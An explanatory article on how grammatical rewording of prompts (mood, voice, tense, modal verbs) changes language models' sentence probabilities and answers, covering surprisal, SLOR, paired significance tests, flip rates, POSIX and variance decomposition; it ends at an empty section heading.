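# How Grammatical Phrasing Changes the Probabilities and Answers of Language Models

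## What is a language model's probability, and what is grammatical variation?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given some text, it gives every possible next word a probability. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. English lets a writer put roughly the same content into many grammatical forms, such as a question or a command, the active or the passive voice, or a sentence with *can* or with *must*. The model assigns each form its own probability, and each may produce a different answer when used as a prompt. Linguists use the probabilities to study what models have learned about grammar. People who test models care more about the answers, because a test score is hard to interpret if it depends on the choice between *do* and *would*.

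### From tokens to the probability of a sentence

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens correspond roughly to words, but words in other languages are split more. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. The model uses the tokens so far, called the context, to assign a probability to every token that could come next. In the textbook's example, after "So long and thanks for", *all* has a probability of 0.44, *the* 0.33, *your* 0.15 and *that* 0.08. To generate text, the program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process. Once *all* has been added, *the* has a probability of 0.77.

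The same numbers give a probability for a whole string. By the chain rule of probability, it is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each given the ones before it (the vertical bar stands for "given"):

$$P(w_1 \dots w_n) = P(w_1)\, P(w_2 \mid w_1)\, P(w_3 \mid w_1 w_2) \cdots P(w_n \mid w_1 \dots w_{n-1})$$

This product is the sentence probability. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) calculate it in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, for a model small enough to check by hand. The model predicts each word from only the previous one, whereas a large language model uses the whole context. Its probabilities are calculated from word counts in 9,332 sentences that people put to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley. The word *i* occurs 2,533 times and is followed by *want* 827 times, so the probability of *want* after *i* is 0.33. The probability of the string "i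 want english food" is calculated as follows.

| Token | Probability, given the word before | Surprisal in nats |
|---|---|---|
| i | 0.25 (at the start of a sentence) | 1.39 |
| want | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| english | 0.0011 | 6.81 |
| food | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| whole string | 0.000045 (the product) | 10.0 (the sum) |

The log-probability of a token or string is the natural logarithm of its probability. Adding log-probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities avoids numbers too small for a computer to store. Surprisal is the negative of the log-probability, so an unlikely token has a high surprisal. Both are measured in nats, and a difference of 1 nat means that one probability is about 2.7 times the other.

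Two thirds of the surprisal in the example comes from the word *english*. Replacing it with *chinese* leaves the grammar identical but makes the string about six times as probable, a difference of 1.8 nats, because the people of Berkeley asked for Chinese food more often. A sentence's probability always depends on both how likely anyone is to express the content and how likely they are to express it in that form.

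The table leaves out one factor. Jurafsky and Martin also multiply in the probability that the sentence stops after *food*, 0.68, which brings the product down to 0.000031. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) makes the end marker part of the definition of a language model. Without an end marker, the probabilities of all strings of any given length would add up to one, so the model would define a separate distribution for each length instead of a single distribution over sentences.

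Long strings tend to be improbable whatever their quality, because every additional token multiplies the total probability by a number no greater than one. This affects comparisons between active and passive sentences, since the passive is usually longer. Perplexity corrects for length by taking the exponential of the average surprisal per token. In the example, 10.0 nats over four tokens is 2.5 nats each, and the exponential of 2.5 is about 12.2, so the model is roughly as uncertain at each step as if it had to choose among twelve equally likely words. Perplexity and sentence probability can rank two wordings in opposite orders. If one wording has three tokens at 4 nats each and another has five tokens at 3 nats each, the longer one is less probable as a whole (15 nats against 12) but has the lower perplexity (about 20 against 55).

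Surprisal is easier to work with than perplexity when comparing two wordings token by token. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) points out that surprisals, unlike perplexities, add up along a sentence. The gap in surprisal between two tokens also depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. Halving a token's probability raises its surprisal by 0.69 nats, whether the probability falls from 0.2 to 0.1 or from 0.002 to 0.001. The token's perplexity rises by 5 in the first case and by 500 in the second.

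### The prompt, the answer and the score

A prompt is the text a user gives to a model, and the model answers it by predicting one token after another. Jurafsky and Martin use the prompt "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?" followed by "A:". The training text contains many questions followed by their answers, so *Charles* has a high probability as the next token, and *Darwin* has a high probability after *Charles*.

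A longer prompt helps to separate three quantities that are easy to confuse. *The language of prompting* (Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova, 2023) reports an experiment on rephrased instructions. One of its prompts begins with "Do you want to watch this movie based on this movie review?", followed by a one-line review ("An entertaining British hybrid of comedy, caper thrills and quirky romance") and "Choices: yes or no? Answer:". The correct answer is *yes*.

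The wording of this prompt has a sentence probability, and a perplexity, of its own. Nobody needs to ask the model for an answer in order to compute them. The word *yes*, coming after the prompt, has an answer probability. The chain rule connects the two:

$$P(\text{prompt and answer}) = P(\text{prompt}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})$$

The probability of a wording and the probability of an answer given that wording are separate factors, so neither mathematically determines the other. A model can give its answer a probability near 1 or near one half, whether the wording is unusual or common.

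Accuracy is the share of test items on which the chosen answer is correct, so it describes a whole test rather than a single prompt. Leidinger and colleagues ran each instruction on 500 items per dataset, so one percentage point of accuracy equals five items. For each item, they chose the permitted word with the highest log-probability, even if a word outside the list had a higher one. Recording only the chosen word loses information about the probabilities. Suppose *yes* is correct, and a rewording lowers its probability from 0.30 to 0.24 while raising that of *no* from 0.20 to 0.23. The probability of *yes* has changed considerably, but the chosen answer and the accuracy are the same. If another 0.02 shifted from *yes* to *no*, the chosen answer would be wrong.

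People use some wordings far more often than others, so a model that gave all wordings the same probability would predict text poorly. But people who rely on a model's answers want the same answer to two prompts that mean the same thing.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

The type of model that receives the prompt also matters. In pretraining, developers train a neural network to predict the next token in billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text and so may continue an instruction instead of carrying it out. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early GPT model that received the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" and produced "The small dog crossed the road." Given a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another request, to explain gravity. Both outputs are plausible continuations of text on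 a web page.

Developers make an instruction-tuned model by further training a base model on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses. The model still trains on next-token prediction, but in the version that Jurafsky and Martin describe, the training signal comes only from the response, and the instruction serves as context. This training directly optimizes answer probabilities. It also changes the probability that the model assigns to an instruction's wording, but only as a side effect, because the same parameters produce both. Current chatbots then go through two more stages. One trains them towards responses that people prefer, and the other rewards correct results on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics.

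### Mood, voice, tense and modal verbs

Leidinger and colleagues illustrate the grammatical changes with one short question about a film review.

| Property | Form | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | question (interrogative) | Do you find this movie review positive? |
| | statement (indicative) | You find this movie review positive. |
| | command (imperative) | Tell me if you find this movie review positive. |
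| Voice | active | Do you find this movie review positive? |
| | passive | Is this movie review found positive? |
| Tense | past | Did you find this movie review positive? |
| | future | Will you find this movie review positive? |
| Modal verb | *must* (likewise *can, could, may, might, should, would*) | Must you find this movie review positive? |

Mood is the difference between stating, asking and commanding. Voice is whether the grammatical subject does the action (active) or receives it (passive). Leidinger and colleagues call this distinction "aspect", but grammarians usually call it "voice" and use "aspect" for how an event unfolds in time (*she reads* versus *she is reading*). Tense places the event in the past, present or future. A modal verb is an auxiliary that adds possibility, permission or obligation.

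### Which of these changes keep the content?

By a strict standard, none of the rewordings in the table leaves the question unchanged. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, hold that any two utterances with different words convey at least slightly different messages. Their mathematical treatment counts even "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" as two messages, though they grant that the underlying meaning is arguably the same. A looser standard is more useful here, which is whether one wording could be true, or deserve a *yes*, in circumstances where the other would not.

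Changing a sentence from active to passive usually keeps its content the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives "Mary saw John" and "John was seen by Mary" as a standard example, with some difference in what a speaker suggests by choosing one over the other. But sometimes the content changes. "Every critic praised one film" allows each critic to have praised a different film, while "One film was praised by every critic" suggests that they all praised the same one. A passive can also leave out who does the action. The passive in the table drops *you*, so the question becomes whether people in general find the review positive. The prompts in Leidinger and colleagues' voice comparison keep the doer, so "Do people like this movie" becomes "Is this movie liked by people".

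Mood is harder, and philosophers have argued about it for more than a century. The logician Gottlob Frege held in 1918 that a question and the matching statement contain the same thought, to which the statement adds an assertion and the question adds a request. Later writers extended this to commands, which Frege had not done. On their view, "The door is shut", "Is the door shut?" and "Shut the door!" share one proposition, which the speaker asserts, asks about or orders someone to make true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a rival approach that gives each mood its own kind of content. On this approach, a question expresses the set of its possible complete answers, and a command expresses a property that is added to the hearer's to-do list.

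Starr argues in *Mood, Force and Truth* that mood contributes to the meaning of a sentence in the same way as tense does. His evidence is that words such as *and*, *but* and *if* can join clauses that differ in mood. "Gabe ate, but did Josh eat?" joins a statement to a question, and "If Zoyd comes, hide your prescription drugs!" puts a condition on a command. If mood were added only after a sentence's content was complete, these words could join only contents that had no mood yet.

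A test of a language model doesn't need to settle this, provided that the same reply is correct in each mood. Leidinger and colleagues' prompts meet that condition with the help of added wording. The true imperative form of their question would be "Find this movie review positive!", which orders the model to give a positive verdict instead of asking for its verdict. Their imperative starts with "Tell me if", so it still contains the question. The bare statement "You find this movie review positive" doesn't call for a reply, but the closing line about choices makes it something to accept or reject.

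Changes in tense and modal verb fail the looser standard. Someone who found a review positive last year may not find it so next year, so the past and future versions can have different correct answers. Changing the modal verb often alters the meaning more, although *would* stays fairly close to the plain question. "Must you find this movie review positive?" asks about an obligation, while "May you find this movie review positive?" either asks about permission or is not a question, since Starr lists "May he sing!" among the forms that express a wish. Leidinger and colleagues intend the modals as degrees of certainty, but even then the right answers can differ. For a lukewarm review, one could reasonably answer *yes* to "Might this movie review be positive" and *no* to "Must this movie review be positive". Their test set includes both prompts, describes its prompts as "semantically equivalent"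 and marks both against the same answer key, so a model whose answers reflected the difference between *might* and *must* would lose accuracy.

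## How is sensitivity to phrasing measured?

To measure the effect of grammar alone, researchers need wordings that differ in one grammatical feature and otherwise mean the same thing. Replacing *might* with *must* changes the meaning of a question, so a test that treats the two versions as equivalent measures the effect of meaning as well as grammar. Researchers then score the wordings, or the model's answers to them, and check whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

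### Writing the variants

Writing prompts by hand gives the most control over how they differ. Leidinger and colleagues wrote 550 prompts in parallel sets. For mood, they wrote ten questions, ten statements and ten commands that match one another line by line, all in the present tense and the active voice. If a model is more accurate on the questions than on the statements, tense and voice can't be the reason. The drawback is that ten prompts are a small sample of the ways to ask whether a film review is positive.

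*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) uses software to rewrite thousands of test questions. First, a parser, a program that labels the grammatical role of each word, identifies which changes a sentence allows. The rule for turning an active sentence into a passive one requires a subject and a direct object, and it excludes sentences whose main verb is *have*, because "A laptop is had by the teacher" is ungrammatical. If several changes are possible, the software picks one at random. A language model then receives the sentence, the chosen change and the parts to move, and writes the new version.

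Changing only one grammatical feature of a question is difficult. In one test item, "Which of the following approaches expresses this?" becomes "This is expressed by which of the following approaches?" This changes the voice from active to passive, but it also moves the question phrase, which normally comes first in English, to the end. A drop in accuracy on the new version could come from either change.

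Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance with Causal Tracing*, put the rules in the prompt instead of using the parser. They asked a model to rewrite 239 policy statements, keeping the doer in a *by*-phrase, leaving modal verbs and negation unchanged, and reporting when the change was impossible. They checked every output by hand and obtained 194 valid changes of voice, but only 122 valid versions with a support verb ("make a request for" instead of "request"). The two constructions were therefore tested on partly different sentences, which may explain some of the difference in their results.

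A looser method is to translate a prompt through a chain of languages and back into English. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2025) chose languages with different structures so that translation would change the wording. This produces natural variety, but several features of the phrasing change at once, so the method can show that phrasing matters without identifying which change, such as a passive or a modal verb, was responsible.

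### Checking that the meaning is kept

A parser can't check whether a rewording keeps the original meaning. "Every critic praised one film" meets every condition of Kostić and colleagues' rule for passives, but its passive, "One film was praised by every critic", suggests that they all praised the same film. Their separate procedure for replacing words with synonyms has a similar problem. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, it changed the answer "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities", despite instructions to keep technical terms.

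Embeddings offer an easy automatic check of whether two phrasings have similar meanings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a sentence, after training that gives sentences with similar meanings similar lists. The cosine distance between two embeddings is zero when the lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Hu and colleagues used it to grade pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences by how closely their meanings matched. The more distant the embeddings, the weaker the correlation between the two sentences' log-probabilities, so the distance captures something relevant. But it measures overall similarity, and adding *not* can reverse a sentence's meaning while changing little else. It is probably too coarse to tell whether *may* and *might* are interchangeable in a given prompt.

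Human readers also miss errors in rewrites. Huang and colleagues' example of a valid rewrite turns a sentence containing "a vaccination certificate" into "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers of events should be able to request". This breaks their own rule that *a* must stay *a*, and it also suggests that organizers should be able to request the certificate and nothing else.

Kunievsky and Evans combined the methods. A model filtered the paraphrases, embeddings helped select a varied set, and human raters confirmed that the results largely kept the meaning. They acknowledge that small shifts in meaning may remain, but argue that these can't explain differences between models, because every model receives the same prompts. This would follow if small shifts affected all models equally. But a model that detects them better than others would look more sensitive to phrasing, even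 though it was responding to the change in meaning.

### Scoring a sentence

Three scores are in common use for the wording itself. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016) compared them, along with several others, as predictors of how acceptable people find a sentence:

$$\text{total} = \log P_m(S) \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{\log P_m(S)}{|S|} \qquad \text{SLOR} = \frac{\log P_m(S) - \log P_u(S)}{|S|}$$

Here $P_m(S)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the sentence $S$, $|S|$ is the number of tokens, and $P_u(S)$ is the product of the tokens' individual frequencies. Pauls and Klein introduced SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, in 2012 for a different task.

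In *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018) explain the subtraction in SLOR with two sentences, "He is a citizen of France" and "He is a citizen of Tuvalu". Both are equally fluent, but *Tuvalu* is a rarer word, so the second sentence will usually have a lower total and mean log-probability. SLOR removes the part of the difference that comes from the word's rarity. Hu and colleagues show that SLOR equals the average amount by which context raises each token's log-probability above its value in isolation.

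The following example is invented. It compares an active sentence with its passive, counting the full stop as a token.

| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The teacher bought the laptop. | The laptop was bought by the teacher. |
| Tokens | 6 | 8 |
| Total log-probability (nats) | -30 | -34 |
| Word-frequency total (nats) | -48 | -58 |
| Mean per token | -5.0 | -4.25 |
| SLOR | (-30 + 48) / 6 = 3.0 | (-34 + 58) / 8 = 3.0 |

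The active sentence has 4 nats less total surprisal than the passive, which makes it about 55 times as probable. But the passive has the lower mean surprisal per token. It has two more tokens, *was* and *by*, but only 4 more nats in total, and 2 nats per extra token is well below the active sentence's average of 5. Perplexity is calculated from the mean, so it is also lower for the passive, at about 70 compared with 148 for the active. The two sentences have equal SLOR scores because SLOR corrects for word frequency, and *was* and *by* are common words, so the correction removes the passive's advantage per token.

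These results are all correct, but each score suits a different comparison. The total gives the probability of the exact string, so it is the right score for finding which of two sentences the model would produce more often. But it can't show whether a passive sentence scores lower because the model finds passives less probable or just because the sentence has two more tokens. The mean is suited to comparing how predictable prompts of different lengths are, but predictable filler improves it. SLOR comes closest to measuring how well the words fit together. If two wordings consist of the same tokens in a different order, all three scores rank them the same way, because the length and word frequencies are identical. When *must* replaces *can*, the total and the mean still agree as long as the number of tokens stays the same, but SLOR may rank the two wordings differently.

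Calculating SLOR also requires word frequencies. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) counts them using the model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so that both log-probabilities describe the same units. The training text is often secret, so Hu and colleagues estimated the frequencies from a million items of web text instead.

SLOR follows human judgement slightly better than the mean does. Kann and colleagues compared the scores with people's fluency ratings of 2,955 sentences that software had shortened. With a model that read whole words, the correlation was 0.45 for SLOR, 0.40 for the mean and 0.33 for perplexity. The mean and perplexity rank any set of sentences identically. Perplexity does worse only because its exponential stretches out the scores of the least predictable sentences, which weakens a linear correlation. With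 a model that read pieces of words, as current models do, SLOR's lead over the mean shrank from 0.05 to 0.02.

SLOR also corrects too much. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, replaced its fixed weights with two numbers that they fitted to human ratings of 1,450 sentences:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\log P_m(S) - \beta \log P_u(S) + \gamma}{|S|}$$

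SLOR is the special case in which β is 1 and γ is 0. The best β was below 1, which means that SLOR corrects too much for word frequency. Larger models needed less of this correction. The best γ was above 0, which raises the scores of short sentences most. The fitted version's correlation with human ratings was up to 0.17 higher than SLOR's. In the invented example, the active and passive tie under SLOR. With the fitted weights, the active scores higher if γ is greater than 18 × (1 − β) and the passive scores higher if γ is smaller, so the result depends on the model. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that a score called PenLP, which corrects only for length, predicts human ratings better than SLOR for more recent models. A tie or a small gap in SLOR is therefore weak evidence that two wordings are equally fluent.

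Researchers should compare sentences within matched pairs, whichever score they use. Hu and colleagues pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from five collections and measured how often a random grammatical sentence scored above a random ungrammatical one. This happened no more than 75% of the time with any score, compared with 50% for guessing. Within matched pairs, the same models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. Unless two sentences share the same content, differences in content can affect their probabilities enough to hide the effect of grammar.

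### Comparing accuracies

For answers, the simplest measure is the accuracy spread, which is the accuracy of the best wording minus that of the worst. It is useful for estimating how much a test score could depend on the choice of wording. Adding wordings can widen the spread but never narrow it, so a spread over five wordings is not comparable with one over fifty.

A difference in accuracy may also be an accident of the items. Because the model answers the same items under both wordings, a paired test can look at what happened to each one. McNemar's test, which Kostić and colleagues applied to each of 23 models, uses only the items where the two wordings differ in correctness. If $b$ answers went from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, the statistic is

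$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Suppose that rewording 500 questions reduces a model's correct answers by 10, so its accuracy falls by 2 percentage points. If 30 answers changed from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, McNemar's statistic is 2.0. If rewording were equally likely to help and to harm, a value at least that large would occur about 16% of the time, so the drop could easily be chance. If instead 12 answers changed from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by the same 2 points, but the statistic is 7.1, and a value at least that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

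Other tests compare overall accuracies. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes the difference in accuracy for each pair, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether the large ones mostly go in the same direction. Leidinger and colleagues used it to compare paired prompts, and Kostić and colleagues used it to compare their 23 models' scores before and after rewriting. The Friedman test compares three or more forms, such as the three moods, by ranking them within each matched set of prompts. Neither test assumes that the differences follow a bell curve.

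The choice of test determines whether a result generalizes to new items or to new prompts. McNemar's test treats the items as the sample, so it can show that one particular rewording would lower accuracy on further items of the same kind, but not that passives in general would. Testing the broader claim requires a large enough sample of prompts. With only five pairs of prompts, the Wilcoxon test can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however large the effect, because its smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 0.06.

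People choosing between models may care more about how the models rank than about their scores. Kostić and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. Tau depends only on order, so it can be 1 even if every model's score has dropped by ten points. They counted two rankings as strictly equivalent if tau was above 0.9 and moderately equivalent if it was above 0.8.

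### Flips, probabilities and distances

Comparing accuracy before and after a rewording misses changes that cancel out. If the rewording turns 30 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same although 60 answers have changed. The flip rate, the share of items on which the rewording changes the answer, includes all 60. It also includes switches from one wrong answer to another, and it can be used for opinion questions, which have no answer key.

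A model that picks tokens at random can change its answer even when the prompt stays the same. Huang and colleagues, who asked models to rate political statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), therefore drew 30 ratings for every wording. They counted a flip only if the ratings leaned clearly to one side for the original and clearly to the other for the rewrite. When the rewrite negated the statement, a consistent model should switch sides, so they counted a flip if it clearly stayed on the same side. This rule removes most of the noise, but it also excludes every pair in which either wording got an unclear answer, such as when a rewording moves a model from firm agreement to neutrality.

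A flip rate also leaves out how confident the model was. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, propose an index based on answer probabilities instead. Take $N$ wordings $x_1, \dots, x_N$ of one prompt, and let $y_j$ be the response that the model generates after wording $x_j$. The sensitivity for this set is

$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{\left| \log P(y_j \mid x_i) - \log P(y_j \mid x_j) \right|}{L_j}$$

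Each term compares a response's log-probability after another wording with its log-probability after the wording that produced it. Logarithms make halving and doubling a probability changes of equal size, and the absolute value (the outer vertical bars) keeps rises and falls from cancelling. $L_j$ is the number of tokens in the response $y_j$, and dividing by it stops long responses from dominating. The sum covers all $N(N-1)$ pairings of a response with a wording that didn't produce it, and the fraction in front turns the sum into an average. POSIX, short for prompt sensitivity index, is the mean of ψ over all the prompts in a dataset.

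The index should rise when a model gives many different responses, when it spreads them evenly instead of mostly repeating one, when their meanings diverge, and when its confidence in the same response varies. Chatterjee and colleagues found the expected correlations for all four. Llama-3-8B scored 0.11 for paraphrases of multiple-choice questions. If the logarithm is natural, this means another wording typically changed the probability of a response by a factor of about 1.12 per token.

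POSIX can't replace the flip rate, because ψ can be the same whether or not the model's answer changes. In one invented case, a model answers *yes* to both wordings, with probability 0.9 after the first and 0.6 after the second. In another, it answers *yes* after the first wording and *no* after the second, each with probability 0.6, and the alternative answer has probability 0.4 each time. In every comparison the smaller probability is two thirds of the larger, so ψ is 0.41 in both cases. Chatterjee and colleagues also note that two responses with the same meaning but different words can produce a high value.

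The index also requires a lot of computation. Each set contained an original prompt and 20 variants, so the index needs 441 probabilities per question, or about six million for a test of 14,000 questions. Nobody can compute it for a model that returns only text, because it requires access to the probabilities.

POSIX and the flip rate both ignore whether two answers are close to each other. On a scale from 1 to 7, moving from 6 to 7 is a smaller change than moving from 6 to 2. The Wasserstein distance takes this into account: it is the least amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution of answers into the other, multiplied by how far it moves. Huang and colleagues calculate it from running totals,

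$$W_1(p,q) = \sum_{d=1}^{7} \left| F_p(d) - F_q(d) \right|$$

where $F_p(d)$ is the probability of an answer of $d$ or lower after one wording, and $F_q(d)$ the same after the other. Moving a probability of 0.2 from answer 6 to answer 7 gives a distance of 0.2, and moving it from 6 to 2 gives 0.8. The distance is useful for ratings and makes no sense for options A to D, which have no order. It also doesn't register when an opinion changes sides. Moving from 3 to 5 crosses the neutral point and moving from 5 to 7 doesn't, but both count as two steps.

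### Splitting the variance

A model that answered *yes* to every question with the same confidence would have a flip rate and a POSIX of zero. Kunievsky and Evans therefore require two things of a model that understands what users want: its answers should stay the same when only the wording changes, and they should change when the request does. Their method asks a set of different requests in several wordings each, samples several answers to every wording, and splits the variance of the answers into three parts:

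$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[v \mid \text{content}]\big)}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(E[v \mid \text{wording}] \mid \text{content}\big)\big]}_{\text{phrasing}} + \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(v \mid \text{wording})\big]}_{\text{sampling noise}}$$

Here $v$ is the answer as a number, and $E$ means an average. In an invented example, a model rates one policy 6 on average in the active and 5 in the passive, and rates a second policy 2 in the active and 3 in the passive. The policies average 5.5 and 2.5, each 1.5 from their midpoint, so the content part of the variance is 1.5² = 2.25. Each wording is 0.5 from its policy's average, so the phrasing part is 0.5² = 0.25. If repeated answers to the same wording have a variance of 0.5, the total variance is 3.0, of which 75% is content, 8% phrasing and 17% noise.

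Noise can inflate the phrasing part, because an average over 25 sampled answers is still partly random. Two wordings would get slightly different averages even if the model treated them identically. Kunievsky and Evans correct for this with analysis of variance, a standard statistical method. Because the phrasing part is based on averages, it also misses a rewording that changes a steady 4 into an even mix of 1s and 7s. The average would stay at 4, and the change would be counted as noise.

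Answers with no natural numerical value, such as *approve* and *reject*, have no variance, so Kunievsky and Evans split the entropy (the average surprisal of the answer) instead. The content part is how much knowing the request reduces the entropy, the phrasing part is how much knowing the exact wording reduces it further, and the noise is the entropy that remains.

Percentages are hard to compare across tests. If the two policies in the invented case had been further apart, the content part would have been larger and the phrasing share smaller, even though the model reacted to the passive in the same way. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by also reporting the phrasing part in points on the rating scale. They define the phrasing part as half the average squared gap between the ratings of the original and the rewrite, so doubling it and taking the square root gives the typical gap,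 which is one point out of seven in the invented case.

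## Why does rewording change a sentence's probability, and is the less probable wording less fluent?

A model that predicts text well gives an unusual wording a lower probability than a common one, even if both are correct English. Grammatical errors also lower a sentence's probability, because most sentences people write don't contain them. Unlikely content lowers it too. The probability alone isn't enough to tell which of these causes is responsible, and much of the disagreement about what sentence probabilities can show comes from this.

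### Messages and errors

Hu and colleagues separate the causes with a simple account of how text comes about. A writer has a message $m$ in mind and puts it into words, either following the grammar ($g = 1$) or making an error ($g = 0$). The probability of a string $s$ adds up all the ways in which it could arise:

$$P(s) = \sum_{m} \sum_{g \in \{0,1\}} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

Here $P(m)$ is how often people want to express the message $m$, $P(g \mid m)$ is how often they express it with grammaticality $g$ (with or without an error), and $P(s \mid m, g)$ is how often the result is the string $s$.

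The account assumes that each message has exactly one grammatical wording, and that an error produces a string close to that wording. Let ε be the probability of making an error and $K$ the number of different errors that are possible at each step. One particular error then multiplies the probability by about ε/$K$, and a second error multiplies it by the same factor again. Because errors are rare, nearly all of a grammatical sentence's probability comes from writers who meant exactly that. This gives two approximations:

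$$\log P(\text{grammatical}) \approx \log P(m) \qquad \log P(\text{one error}) \approx \log P(m) + \log \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

The second term on the right is negative, so an error always lowers the probability if the message stays the same. If the message also changes, the ungrammatical string can be more probable than the grammatical one. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the eight strings that combine *The* or *A*, *moon* or *moons*, and *emerge* or *emerges*. Three of them are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, assigned a higher surprisal to the grammatical "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge".

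This can happen in a model that predicts perfectly. Suppose that people write about the moon emerging 1,000 times as often as about several moons emerging, and that they drop the final *s* of *emerges* one time in 100. "The moon emerge" is then still ten times as probable as "The moons emerge", a difference of 2.3 nats.

The two strings differ by a single letter, and Hu and colleagues count them among the minimal pairs in their set. But "The moon emerge" is also one error away from "The moon emerges", which a writer more probably meant. So two strings can differ by only one letter and still express different messages. The derivation of the formulas above assumes there are no such cases, but people who write test sentences have to look for them.

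### Two correct wordings of one meaning

Neither an active sentence nor its passive contains an error, so only the probability of the message remains. Hu and colleagues define a message as a meaning together with a choice of wording, which is what allows them to give each message a single grammatical form. To compare paraphrases, the two parts have to come apart again:

$$P(m) = P(\text{meaning}) \times P(\text{wording} \mid \text{meaning})$$

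If the active and the passive have the same meaning, and no other, its probability cancels:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{active sentence})}{P(\text{passive sentence})} \approx \log \frac{P(\text{active wording} \mid \text{meaning})}{P(\text{passive wording} \mid \text{meaning})}$$

The gap in log-probability is therefore the logarithm of the ratio between how often writers use one form and how often they use the other. Suppose that, of the people who write that a teacher bought a laptop, 90% use the active and 10% the passive. A perfect predictor gives the active nine times the probability of the passive, a gap of log 9, or about 2.2 nats. If some people write *purchased* instead of *bought*, both percentages shrink, but the gap stays the same as long as their ratio does.

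A gap of zero would be a mistake here. A model that gave the two forms equal probabilities would have an average surprisal of 0.69 nats for the choice between them, compared with 0.33 for a model whose probabilities matched their true shares. Training reduces surprisal, so it moves a model away from equal probabilities and towards the shares in its training text.

A gap can also be too large. If the model's gap were 5 nats, it would give the active about 148 times the probability of the passive, and so underestimate the ratio of passive to active use by a factor of about 16. Detecting this error requires knowing how often writers choose each form for this meaning, but most sentences are too rare to count. The overall frequency of passives in English is a poor substitute, because the choice depends on the content. Newspapers, for example, often report an arrest in the passive, since readers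 care more about the suspect than about the officer.

The choice of wording also depends on the surrounding text. A model scores an isolated sentence as if it opened a text. After a paragraph about the laptop, "The laptop was bought by the teacher" continues the topic and becomes more likely. A difference in probability between two isolated sentences therefore may not hold in the middle of a document or prompt.

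If two wordings differ in meaning, the probabilities of their meanings no longer cancel when the wordings are compared. Part of the probability of "Every critic praised one film" comes from writers who mean that the critics praised different films, and these writers would not have considered the passive, "One film was praised by every critic." When *must* replaces *might*, the difference in probability also reflects how often people ask about necessity and about possibility.

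### When the answer probability should stay the same

The same argument does not make all variation in answers reasonable, but it does explain why a text predictor has some. The wording of a question can carry information about who is asking and what reply they expect. Let $c$ stand for the circumstances in which someone asks. For a perfect predictor of text,

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{wording}) = \sum_{c} P(\text{answer} \mid \text{meaning}, c)\; P(c \mid \text{wording})$$

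if the wording affects the reply only through what it reveals about the circumstances. "Isn't this review positive?" has the same correct answer as "Is this review positive?", but people tend to ask it when they already think that the review is positive. If people who reply to such questions often go along with the questioner, *yes* becomes more probable after the negative form, and a perfect predictor will reproduce this. Someone who wants the model's verdict on the review doesn't want it to change for that reason.

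Accurate prediction and stable answers are therefore different goals. If everyone gives the same answer in all circumstances, the first factor in the sum doesn't depend on $c$, so learning something about the questioner makes no difference and an accurate model's answers are also stable. The goals conflict when people's replies vary, as with matters of opinion or facts that many people get wrong. A base model that answers the two questions about the review differently may be predicting text correctly, though the same behaviour is a fault in a chatbot used to classify reviews.

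When a user rewords a question to a chatbot, the content of the answer should stay the same, but its wording may change. A natural reply to "Did the teacher buy the laptop?" is "Yes, she did", and to "Was the laptop bought by the teacher?" it is "Yes, it was". The rewording should therefore change the probability of *she* as the next word after *yes*, but not the probability of *yes* itself. Users who write longer requests may also want the reply to match their tone. On a test with fixed options and one correct answer, there is no such reason for the choice to depend on the phrasing, if the rewording keeps the meaning.

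### Tests on pairs of sentences

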